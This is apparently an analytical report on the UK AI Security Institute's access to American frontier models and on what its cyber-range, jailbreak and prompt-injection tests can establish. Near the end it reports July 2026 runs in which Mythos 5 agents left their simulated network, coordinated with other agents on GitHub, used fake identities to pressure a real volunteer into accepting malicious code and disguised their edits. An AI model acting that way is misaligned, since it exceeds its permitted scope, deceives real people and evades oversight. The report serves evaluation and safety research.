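On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. According to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. According to enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, Politico's sources were a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official. All three sources were anonymous, and neither company confirmed or denied the request. The request very probably happened, because the American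 and British officials gave consistent accounts and the American official defended the policy.

The official gave Politico two reasons for it: the companies were American, and "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". If that was true, the US government must have finished with Mythos 5, Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra before AISI started on them. That is possible, at least for Astra, which OpenAI had submitted for American review. Or the official may have been presenting a new policy as an established one.

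The reported request was only for America to test models first, but AISI could still lose most of its testing time. Suppose a company gives the US government a finished model 40 days before launch, and the review takes 30 days, the maximum for government access under Trump's voluntary testing framework. AISI would then have ten days, enough for a light test but not for the intensive work that the most dangerous models need.

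The wait might be longer than ten days. The official said the government also wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. Unlike a test, that work has no natural end, and nobody has said publicly how secure the systems would have to be before AISI could get access.

It is unclear which models the request affected. ITPro linked it to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the two companies had launched on 22 September, but no official quoted in the press named them. By the time Politico published its story, AISI could have used the public versions of those models like any other customer. If the companies had withheld the models before launch, AISI would have lost the chance to test them before the public could use them, and perhaps also access to versions with fewer safeguards.

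The British government avoided publicly criticising Washington. AISI told ITPro that it continued to work closely with the US government and with both companies, and that the risks of AI "do not stop at national borders".

### Restored access in October

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reinstated AISI's access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. According to Butcher's summary, this followed behind-the-scenes lobbying by Narayan. Politico, however, had mentioned only OpenAI and Anthropic. Either the September request covered more companies than Politico knew, or the Telegraph was listing every company that shares models with AISI.

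The next day, Narayan said on the record that AISI was evaluating "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon", according to The Indian Express. Argon, the only model he named, comes from Google, so his example did not show that OpenAI or Anthropic had resumed sharing. Ministers had never confirmed that AISI had lost access beyond Mythos 5.1, which made it hard for them to say exactly what access it had regained.

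Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) wrote in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that access returned after 17 days, which is the time between Politico's report on 24 September and the Telegraph's. The White House may have made its request well before Politico's report, and AISI had been without Mythos 5.1 since the model's release on 1 September, 40 days before the Telegraph's story.

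The clearest evidence that OpenAI was sharing again came in December, when AISI published its tests of GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI had put the model on sale about two weeks earlier, and it confirmed that AISI had tested a pre-release version, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. AISI's access was also fairly deep. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that the version AISI tested lacked the public version's protections against cyber attacks. The National Cyber Security Centre used the results to advise British organisations to take legacy systems offline and to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date. It is unclear whether American officials had tested the model first.

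| Model | What happened | AISI's access |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | US order barred foreigners, 12 to 30 June | Before release |
| Mythos 5 | US order barred foreigners, 12 to 30 June | Before release, and again by 25 July |
| GPT-6 Astra | Limited release from early September | Before public release |
| Mythos 5.1 | Released on 1 September to US organisations only | None before release; later access not confirmed |
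| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Launched on 22 September; ITPro linked them to the US request | Early access not confirmed |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google was not among the companies in Politico's report | AISI was testing it by 12 October |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Released in mid-November | Before release |

The evidence is weakest for Anthropic. The Telegraph's report included the company, but Narayan did not name any of its models, and the December tests covered only OpenAI models.

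### Is access under pressure still voluntary?

Anthropic promised the US government more access in the same announcement that reported the end of the export controls. It did not describe the promise as a condition for lifting them. But if The AZB's account of Lutnick's letter is accurate, the Commerce Department could restore the controls if the company broke its promise.

This access is arguably still voluntary. No law required Anthropic to offer it, and no court could order the company to continue. Anthropic was extending an existing practice, having shared models with the American institute since 2024. It said it had also worked with officials for ten weeks on the approach behind Trump's executive order, work that began well before the restrictions. The company also called for "strong regulation" that would apply equally to all frontier developers. On this view, the June dispute changed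 the timing and scale of an offer that Anthropic would have made in some form anyway.

The case against is that Anthropic could not freely withdraw this favour. If it did, it could lose its foreign customers overnight, and its own foreign staff could lose the use of its best models. The government had already done this to the company once, without specifying its concern. OpenAI's behaviour also suggests that the pressure was real. When the White House asked it that month to limit GPT-5.6 to a small number of approved partners, OpenAI said such a process should not become "the long-term default". The AZB reported that critics questioned how the authorities decided which organisations to trust.

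Anthropic still has no legal duty to give the US government access, but in practice it now has little freedom to withdraw that access. The government's position is closer to that of a regulator dealing with a licence holder, but Anthropic lacks the published criteria and right of appeal that licence holders usually have.

The same pressure that makes it risky for Anthropic to refuse CAISI can also make it risky to give Britain's AISI access. Anthropic can still withhold a model from AISI, but it is no longer free to share one whenever it likes. When the White House made its wishes known in September, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publicly defied them.

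### The British debate on a legal duty

Calls to give AISI legal powers predate the events of 2026. When an MP asked about the idea in July 2025, the UK government answered that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use. That approach doesn't help with an unreleased model, which nobody outside the company is using yet. In a parliamentary debate in January 2026, one speaker complained that ministers had promised binding rules for the most powerful models and then stalled (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In another debate in June, a speaker called for principles such as transparency and accountability to have "a statutory footing" (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

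By the summer the government's position had shifted slightly, and Narayan was not ruling out a law. In October, according to Butcher, he planned to tell developers that they could not regulate themselves, and to announce amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The amendments would require operators of critical infrastructure to report more of their AI-related security breaches, but would not require developers to share models with AISI.

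The Joint Committee on Human Rights, drawn from both Houses of Parliament, took evidence from Narayan, Google, Microsoft and Meta. In September 2026 it called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. The committee was concerned with human rights in general, and such a regulator would not necessarily have the power to demand unreleased models. The Ada Lovelace Institute had called for that power in July, before Britain lost access to Mythos 5.1.

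Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI depend less on early access. They would like it to help build a British industry of companies that check AI systems. AISI would develop shared testing tools and help set requirements for the most sensitive uses, such as critical infrastructure, and the national accreditation service would certify companies that met those requirements. They also want AISI to do more research on problems such as identifying AI agents and tracing their actions. They admit that the plan for a testing industry would need a political decision to widen AISI's remit.

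AISI could do much of this even if Washington blocked all its access to American models, which is a strong point in the plan's favour. But the plan would not replace early access. Certified British companies could check a hospital's chatbot or a bank's software, but they would need the same two consents as AISI to test an unreleased American model. Before GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale, work on deployed products could not have shown ministers what it could do.

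### Could a British law obtain a model that America keeps at home?

Parliament could bar companies from selling a frontier model in Britain until AISI had tested it for 30 days with its safeguards off. If the US government did not object, such a law would work well against a reluctant developer. A company that wanted British customers would have to hand over the model on time, and AISI would no longer depend on the company's goodwill.

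The law would protect Britain less if the American government delayed permission to share the model abroad. Suppose the developer launches in the United States on 1 March but doesn't get that permission until 1 April. AISI then has its 30 days, and British customers get the model on 1 May, two months after Americans. AISI would have tested the model before its British release, as the law intended, but Britain would be only partly safer, because criminals in other countries could have been using the model against British computers since March.

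A law on British sales would not affect a model like Mythos 5.1, which the company was not offering in Britain. A broader law could require access from any developer that does business in the country, whether or not it sells the model there. If the US government then issued another order like the one in June, the company would break American law by sharing the model and British law by refusing. It would almost certainly obey the US government, because Washington can bar it from serving foreign customers anywhere, while Britain can threaten only its British business.

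A legal duty would be more useful against an informal request like the one in September. A company that wanted to keep working with AISI could tell the White House that British law required it to, whereas without a law it could only say that it would rather not comply with the request. American companies that faced delays in Britain would also have a reason to lobby Washington to let AISI test sooner. But an administration that opposes foreign regulation of American technology might take offence, and it showed in June that it can get a company to comply with a binding order the same day.

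Google DeepMind might be a partial exception because its headquarters are in London. If its staff there were already using a new model, a British law could apply to them and their offices. But its parent company is American, and an American order could still forbid foreigners to use the model.

The more direct remedy for Washington's veto would be an agreement between the two governments. It could exempt AISI's staff from future restrictions, or at least set a deadline for the American review. Narayan credited the return of access in October to "the conversations we've had" with the US government, and warned that a country reliant on someone else's technology should be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". If the US government barred foreign testers from a model, CAISI could run AISI's tests inside the United States. Some American evaluators already use Inspect, AISI's testing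 software, so parts of this would be fairly easy to arrange. But AISI's staff could not follow up surprising results themselves, and CAISI would decide how much to tell them.

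## What tests can confirm about a model's capabilities

Suppose an institute gets a model early, with its safeguards off, and tells it to break into a practice network. If the model gets in, the testers know that the tested version can do so under the conditions of the test. If it doesn't, they know only that it failed with the prompts, tools and computing budget they gave it.

A test can confirm a company's claim that its model can do something, and one genuine success is enough. Tests can't prove a claim that the model cannot do something, because that claim covers every prompt, tool and budget that anyone might try. One success refutes it, while failed attempts make it more likely to be true, by an amount that depends on how hard the testers tried.

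Most reassuring claims about a model concern what it cannot do, and tests support those claims least well. This is a problem for governments when, for example, a developer says its model is safe to release because it cannot help a beginner build a weapon. According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), AISI's summary of its first two years of testing shows what AI systems "can and cannot currently do". It would be more accurate to say that the summary shows what the systems can do and what they have not yet done in AISI's tests.

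A company can make a negative claim testable by narrowing it. "The model did not solve this task in 20 attempts of 50 million tokens each" describes a test result, which an institute can check by running the same test. Statistics can support "The model would succeed less than 5 percent of the time under these conditions," though this takes more attempts. If someone repeats either claim without its conditions, it becomes broader than the evidence supports.

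Testers need to check a model's successes too, because the model may have found the answer somewhere it should not have looked, exploited a fault in the scoring, or benefited from a mistake in how the testers built the task. If testers adjust their prompts and tools on the same tasks they later score, they will unintentionally overstate what the model can do on new ones, so UK AISI uses separate tasks for adjustment and testing.

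### What a few attempts can show

Testers use repeated attempts to estimate a model's success rate, which is the share of attempts that would succeed if the testers could repeat the test indefinitely without changing anything.

If a model succeeds in three of ten attempts, its estimated success rate is 30 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 7 to 65 percent. A model with a true rate of 7 percent would succeed three or more times in ten only about one time in 40, and a model with a true rate of 65 percent would succeed three or fewer times about as rarely. Any rate in between is reasonably compatible with the result, so the model could be one that rarely succeeds or one that usually does.

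When every attempt fails, the upper limit on the true success rate is simpler to calculate. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Testers find the rate at which this chance is 5 percent and treat any higher rate as implausible. For ten failures, that rate is 1 − 0.05<sup>1/10</sup>, or about 26 percent. The limit is one-sided because a rate can't be lower than zero. To put the rate below 5 percent, testers need 59 failures without a success, since 59 is the smallest *n* for which 0.95<sup>*n*</sup> is below 0.05.

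| Attempts, all failed | Highest plausible success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95 percent |
| 5 | 45 percent |
| 10 | 26 percent |
| 59 | just under 5 percent |
| 299 | just under 1 percent |

Testers often work near the top of this table. When human experts probe a model for dangerous behaviour, they usually try each scenario only once, according to UK AISI. AISI averages five runs for the harder problems in its set of 71 short hacking tasks. Because the set is that large, the average over all of it is much more precise than the result for any one task. But if a government wants to know whether a model can do one particular dangerous thing, five failures still leave considerable uncertainty. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* states that its samples were too small to estimate true success rates precisely.

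Low success rates still matter, because attackers can try again. A model that succeeds 5 percent of the time has about a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. In a real network, a failed attempt might alert the defenders and make later ones harder, but someone attacking many companies at once needs only one of them to be slow to notice.

These calculations assume that the attempts are independent, but a fault in the setup can affect them all. If a broken tool stops the model in every run, testers learn little more from 59 failures than from one. The calculations also assume that the prompts, tools and budget are fixed. From 59 failures with a poor prompt, testers can infer that the model rarely succeeds with that prompt, but not how often it would succeed with a better one.

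### The Last Ones

The Last Ones is a cyber range, a network built for practising attacks. The first checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview completed the simulated attack in three of ten attempts. AISI divided the attack into 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to taking over the whole network. It estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours, which is only a rough measure of the size of the job.

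In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Three of its ten attempts completed all 32, so the other seven must have averaged about 18. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

The three finished attempts show that the tested version could carry out the whole attack without human help once someone had given it network access and told it to attack. They are weaker evidence that Mythos Preview was better than Opus 4.6, which also had ten attempts. If the two models were equally capable and three of the 20 attempts succeeded, all three would be Mythos Preview's by chance about one time in ten. The gap in average steps makes luck a less likely explanation.

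Even step counts can mislead. TechInformed notes that later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, so completing 16 steps is less than half of the job. An average can also hide a model's best attempt. TechInformed reported that Kimi K3, an open-weight model, completed the simulation even though it reached only step 17 on average. An official who saw only the average might have concluded that Kimi K3 could not complete it.

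AISI concluded from the Mythos Preview result that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended networks to which it already had access. The range had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the test did not penalize the model for actions that would normally set off an alarm. AISI said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

The institute was equally careful in interpreting a failure. In April, Mythos Preview did not complete Cooling Tower, a second range that involves operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. The model got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the result provided little evidence about its ability to attack the equipment. A conclusion that Mythos Preview could not attack industrial systems would have been proved wrong within weeks, when a newer checkpoint completed the range.

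OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then became the second model to complete one of AISI's ranges. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, AISI took this as a sign that the gains were not limited to one family of models.

### How scores rise with the computing budget

AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at The Last Ones. *More compute, more capability* reports that none of the models AISI tested completed the range with a budget below 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped every run at 10 million could have recorded 59 failures in 59 attempts and calculated a low upper bound on the model's success rate, even though the model could complete the range with more tokens.

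A larger token budget also has a large effect on shorter hacking tasks. On these, AISI measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a task can take a skilled human before the model's success rate falls to 80 percent. For the best recent models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task, without changing the model, raised the horizon from roughly 2 hours to roughly 14. For one recent model with a shorter horizon, it rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

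Longer tasks need more tokens, so tests with a fixed token budget miss the most worrying abilities first. AISI roughly estimates that an AI agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that would take a person a minute, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for a week's work. AISI has checked this only for hacking and software engineering, and individual tasks vary a lot from the estimate.

Newer models also make better use of a large token budget, so tests with a low limit can understate progress. Over the year to spring 2026, the upward trend in the best models' time horizons was about 60 percent steeper when AISI measured them with 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million. A government that relied on the lower limit would have thought it had longer to prepare.

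On AISI's hacking tasks, each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30 percent with 50 million. That increase is a little over four and a half doublings, so each adds about five points. If the pattern held, 100 million tokens would bring the rate to about 35 percent. The pattern can't continue forever, since a success rate can't exceed 100 percent. Still, a model that looks harmless when tested with a small budget can cross a danger threshold with a larger one.

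Extra computing power does not help on every kind of task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five sets of tasks outside hacking, with much larger computing budgets than usual. The models all used the same basic software, attempted each task five times under each of two conditions, and could submit up to 999 answers per run. The table shows how much their average score rose when the budget increased beyond what published tests typically allow.

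| Tasks | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (work at a computer's command line) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
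| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The mathematics figure comes from only 12 problems, and the reported spread is nearly as large as the gain. Still, it contrasts clearly with the result on HealthBench, where the models hardly improved with a budget more than 600 times as large.

If a model's score stops rising as it gets more tokens, that is about the best evidence a test can give that the model cannot do a task. When another ten million tokens make no difference, a lack of tokens is probably not the problem, but something else may still be holding the score down. McFadyen and colleagues point out that a score can also level off because of time limits or because the software handles a long task badly. A different tool might start the score rising again.

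On the short hacking tasks, scores had not levelled off for any of the ten models analysed, even at 50 million tokens. AISI's figures for those models are therefore lower limits. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had stopped improving, probably because the task was beyond it. The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview had also stopped improving, but it was already completing most of the steps.

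A tester with a fixed supply of tokens must choose between many short attempts and a few long ones. Fifty-nine attempts of 2 million tokens each use 118 million, which is enough for two attempts of 50 million. The short attempts give a much better estimate of how often the model succeeds quickly, while the long ones have a better chance of showing that it can succeed at all. McFadyen and colleagues found that spreading computing power over separate attempts helped least on tasks where the model works in a persistent computer environment and can build on its earlier work. They did not make that comparison for hacking, but an intrusion also takes place in a persistent environment where each step can build on the last. For an institute looking for dangerous abilities, a few long attempts seem the better start.

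An institute could usually afford to do both. In AISI's earlier study, a run limited to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. At the average price, 59 runs of one task would cost about $590, and 59 runs of each of the 71 tasks would cost about $42,000. Time is scarcer than money when the developer is about to release the model.

Elicitation depends on feedback as well as the budget. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated tries added 25.2 percentage points when McFadyen and colleagues told the model whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points when they did not. Success with such feedback is real, but it may not carry over to work in which nobody marks the answers. Hacking results probably do carry over, because an intruder can usually tell whether a password works.

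AISI now tests models at several computing budgets and reports how their results change. It is also trying to define a "minimum informative budget", the point beyond which extra computing power no longer lets a model complete new tasks. Until it has defined this budget, a model's failure on a task means little unless the report also gives the budget used.

### Zero Energy

AISI planted weaknesses in The Last Ones, but Zero Energy, the range it reported on in December 2026, had stronger defences and no planted way in. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy with SpecterOps, an American security company. The range represents the network of a fictional firm that does sensitive commercial research. To succeed, a model had to obtain a credential belonging to an administrator of the research systems. AISI told the models the goal but gave them no hints.

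| Model | Completed runs | Successes | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 | 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Number not given in press reports | 0 | None | None |

GPT-6 Astra lost one run to an infrastructure fault, and that run is not evidence for or against the model's capabilities. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

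By the same calculation as before, 12 successes in 12 runs put GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this range at 78 percent or more, and GPT-6 Astra's 11 successes put its rate at 76 percent or more. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain either result. The 23 successful runs are good evidence about Zero Energy, but AISI has tested only one well-defended network, so the runs are weak evidence of how many others the models could break into.

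AISI gave several caveats about the result. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, so the test did not show what an ordinary customer could do. The range had automatic protection on its machines but no security staff, human or AI, to detect and respond to an intruder. According to Help Net Security, AISI also turned off one of Windows' built-in protections because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users.

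The models were supposed to break into the outer systems first, but AISI's misconfigured router let them reach internal systems from the start. They still had no login credentials. Their successes show that they could take over the research systems from inside the network, but whether they could have got that far from outside remains untested. Mathur says AISI plans to fix the error in the next version and test both starting positions.

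The router mistake also makes it harder to say how wrong the experts were. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design without finding a complete route to the goal, and AISI had expected no public model to solve the range in 2026. Both assessments turned out wrong. But the reviewers were presumably judging the network as AISI had meant to build it. With the router set correctly, the range might have gone unsolved for longer.

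AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) concludes that the models "could successfully compromise a more secure network without human help". AISI regards this result as a minimum. In a passage quoted by Engadget, it believes "that their capabilities likely exceed what we have shared" because the models behaved in ways it had not seen before. Better tools, a larger budget or human guidance might improve on the result.

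The National Cyber Security Centre made a slightly stronger claim than AISI about real networks. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, wrote that it was possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. He also warned that the test does not prove that AI can reliably compromise any well-defended organisation, and is not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. According to Infosecurity Magazine, he thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. The forecast is plausible, but it is based on the centre's knowledge of how British companies defend themselves as well as on the test.

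GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are useful mainly for comparing it with GPT-6.2 Astra. Press accounts don't give the number of attempts GPT-5.6 Sol made, so nobody relying on them can calculate an upper limit for its success rate. The limit would be 45 percent if it made five. But a few failures are enough to show a difference between the two models. If GPT-5.6 Sol made only three attempts and the models were equally capable, all three failures in the 15 combined runs would be its own by chance about once in 455 times. Provided AISI tested both models under the same conditions, it can say with confidence that the newer one was better at this task, but not that the older one was incapable of it.

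### OpenAI's claim about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI states in its system card for GPT-6 Astra that the model meets the company's Critical threshold for cyber capability. According to OpenAI, with "the right tools and access", the model can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step".

OpenAI labels a model Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended, critical real-world systems and write working attacks for them. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish, "given only a high level desired goal". The company based its rating on public and private tests and expert judgement.

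AISI's test fits the condition about complete attacks quite closely.

| What OpenAI claims | What Zero Energy showed | Did AISI confirm it? |
|---|---|---|
| The model needs no step-by-step guidance | It had a goal and no hints | Yes |
| It can carry out an attack on a well-defended target from start to finish | It succeeded in all 11 completed runs | Partly: it started further inside one simulated network than AISI intended |
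| It devises new strategies | AISI had planted no route, and saw research-like behaviour that was new in its ranges | Largely, though this depends on AISI's judgement of what was new |
| It can do this to many systems | AISI used one network | No |
| It can find and exploit unknown flaws in critical real-world systems | AISI used a simulated company | No |

AISI therefore confirmed a substantial part of the claim. cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reported that the behaviour AISI observed supports OpenAI's Critical rating of both Astra models. That seems right, since a model needs to meet only one condition. However, the threshold refers to targets in the plural, and the test had only one target.

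Irregular, a private company that tests models on real software and hardware, supplied some of the missing evidence. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model had a success rate of 63 percent on easy challenges, 30 percent on medium ones and 39 percent on hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 14 and 17 percent at all three levels. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, Elite. These results make the part of OpenAI's claim that concerns real systems more credible, but they don't quite establish it, because "many" and "critical" have no agreed meaning. GPT-6 Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the labels may not match what is difficult for a model.

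A test of one Astra model also doesn't settle what the next one can do. Diario TI reported that AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, shortly before its release, but did not say which checkpoint of GPT-6 Astra AISI used. Testing without the cyber safeguards suits a comparison with OpenAI's claim, because that claim is about what the model can do.

OpenAI's phrase "with the right tools and access" also means that a test can confirm the claim but not disprove it. If GPT-6 Astra had failed all 11 runs, the company could have replied, perhaps correctly, that AISI had used the wrong tools. An institute could ask the developer to name the tools and budget in advance, so that a failure would be evidence against the claim.

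OpenAI claimed a dangerous ability and AISI found one, which is the kind of claim that tests can confirm well. If OpenAI had claimed that GPT-5.6 Sol could not break into a network like Zero Energy, AISI's result would also have been consistent with that claim, but would have proved much less. AISI could strengthen the case for inability by reporting the number of attempts, the budget for each and whether the model was still making progress when testing stopped, though someone with better tools could still overturn it.

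Haigh expects open-weight models to reach a similar level of cyber capability during 2027, according to Help Net Security. Users can remove the safeguards from those models, so a test with the safeguards off will measure the capabilities available to the public.

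## What tests can confirm about safeguards, behaviour and company conduct

People who use a closed model get its safeguards as well as its abilities, so besides describing what the model can do, developers claim that their filters withstand attack, that the model stays within the limits its users set, and that their staff handle it with care. An institute can test the claims about filters and limits, though it can refute them more easily than confirm them. It can learn very little about the company's conduct by testing a model.

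### What hours of attack measure

Testers of safeguards mainly look for universal jailbreaks, which work on many different forbidden requests without being redesigned for each one. A single universal jailbreak disproves a claim that the safeguards can keep out a skilled attacker. If testers find none, this shows only that people with their skills and access did not find one in the time they had, so the result means little unless they report how many hours they spent.

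Testers can roughly estimate how long it takes to find a jailbreak from the hours they spend searching, if they assume that discoveries come at random but at a steady average rate. If the average wait is *m* hours, the chance of finding nothing in *T* hours is e<sup>−*T*/*m*</sup>, which is below 5 percent whenever *m* is less than about a third of *T*. A team that finds nothing in 60 hours can therefore estimate that the average wait is probably at least 20 hours. But real testers learn as they go, so their rate may rise over time.

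Criminals lack an institute's inside information, but there are more of them and they have no deadline. Once one of them publishes a working jailbreak, the others only have to copy it. The hours an institute needs to find a jailbreak therefore measure how hard it is to find the first one, but are a poor guide to how long the safeguards will stop everyone else.

In December 2025 the British Department for Science, Innovation and Technology reported in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. With that increase, an attack that used to take ten minutes would take nearly seven hours, which is a real improvement, but a skilled team could still finish within a working day. The safeguards on every system AISI had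 tested could still be bypassed in some way.

The time needed to jailbreak a model also depends on the subject of the request. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, a tester said that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for requests about biological misuse, but only about ten minutes for other harmful requests. The tester attributed the difference to companies' investment in protecting a narrow set of subjects. A developer that calls its model robust should therefore specify which subjects the claim covers.

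### Published findings and whether anyone checked the fixes

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 with what it called, in the model's system card, its "strongest set of safeguards to date". AISI still developed a universal jailbreak for it in six hours. According to Digital Watch, OpenAI had supplied the test requests itself, so the result can't be attributed to AISI picking unfair ones.

The jailbreak does not refute OpenAI's claim, however, because the company had only compared the safeguards with its own earlier ones, which might have failed sooner. To check the comparison, AISI would have to attack both generations with equal skill and for equal time.

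AISI did even better against OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6. According to the security company Penligent's summary of the model's system card, the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some of them within hours. The jailbreaks kept working during long hacking tasks and did not seem to make the model less capable. OpenAI reproduced the attacks AISI reported and took measures against them, but AISI expected more testing to find similar ones.

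That expectation is a good reason to retest in two stages. Testers should first repeat the original attack to see whether the fix blocks it, then spend more time looking for variations to see whether the underlying weakness remains. If OpenAI made changes between AISI's rounds on GPT-5.6, each later round was in effect a second-stage retest, and the safeguards failed every time.

| Product | Government tester | Hours reported | Outcome | Did the tester check the final fix? |
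|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | CAISI | Not given | An attack that succeeded about half the time | Not stated |
| GPT-5.5, 2026 | AISI | Six | A universal cyber jailbreak | No, because of a configuration problem |
| GPT-5.6, 2026 | AISI | "Within hours" for some jailbreaks | Universal cyber jailbreaks in every round before launch | Not stated |
| Claude Fable 5, 2026 | CAISI | Not given | Strong safeguards before and after a fix, by Anthropic's account | Yes, by Anthropic's account |

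Fable 5 is the only case in the table in which a government tester reportedly examined the repaired safeguards.

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI relied on private testers. Four red-teaming organisations found no jailbreak that met the company's criteria for severity, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). To count, a jailbreak had to get the model to do things that OpenAI's policies forbid without making it much less capable. The testers could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attack, which makes their failure stronger evidence that the safeguards work. But OpenAI did not report how many hours they spent, and failing after a day would be much weaker evidence than failing after a month. The company's own searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help write exploits, and OpenAI says it took measures against them. Its account of this safeguard testing mentions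 neither AISI nor CAISI.

OpenAI claims in the same card that Astra is "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra refused 91.5 percent of a fixed set of hostile cyber prompts, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. Software designed to break earlier GPT models wrote the prompts, which tends to make a newer model look more robust than it is. To reduce this bias, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacking program it had not used in training. It ran the test without the product's safety filters, so the scores measure only the models' trained refusals.

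Two outside results support the claim more directly because the safeguards were on. SecureBio found that Astra refused 82.9 percent of the biology requests that SecureBio thought a product should refuse, compared with 66.2 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also allowed slightly fewer harmless requests, 95.3 percent compared with 99 percent. The security company Gray Swan tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the model reads. Given 15 attempts per scenario, its attacks had an estimated 8.5 percent chance of succeeding against Astra and a 27 percent chance against GPT-5.6 Sol. Gray Swan's result is easier to interpret because the company reported how many attempts the attacker had. Neither result shows how long Astra would resist an expert free to invent new attacks.

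### AISI's July runs

In its July 2026 hacking test, AISI discovered by accident that agents sometimes went outside the intended limits. They were supposed to attack a simulated network, but in 10 of 122 runs they turned to real people and organisations on the open internet.

Of the 19 actions that UK AISI counted as breaking the limits, Mythos 5 took 17, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35. The other five models stayed within the limits in all 44 of their runs.

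Mythos 5 overstepped in about a fifth of the runs, but the runs were not independent, so that share is not a reliable estimate of how often it oversteps. One agent left public messages on the code-sharing site GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, so the nine runs do not represent nine separate decisions to break the rules.

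That effort was serious enough to disprove, on its own, any claim that Mythos 5 always stays within its task. The agent used fake identities to press a volunteer to accept malicious code, and when someone challenged the code in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Scientific American reported that AISI called this the clearest example it had seen of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

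A developer could fairly object that the limits were unclear. OpenAI says the instructions listed the networks agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but didn't specify how agents could use the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge within the intended limits. These faults make the July result weaker evidence that the models defied an order. They are a much weaker excuse for deceiving a volunteer, and AISI says some agents overstepped even when they had the instructions needed to solve the challenge properly.

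### AISI's September simulations

AISI then built a test for this kind of behaviour. It gave GPT-6 Astra difficult hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident and earlier attempts had failed. Other language models simulated the results of everything Astra did, so it could not reach any real system. AISI counted how often Astra carried out a supply-chain attack, planting malicious code in software that other people's systems rely on.

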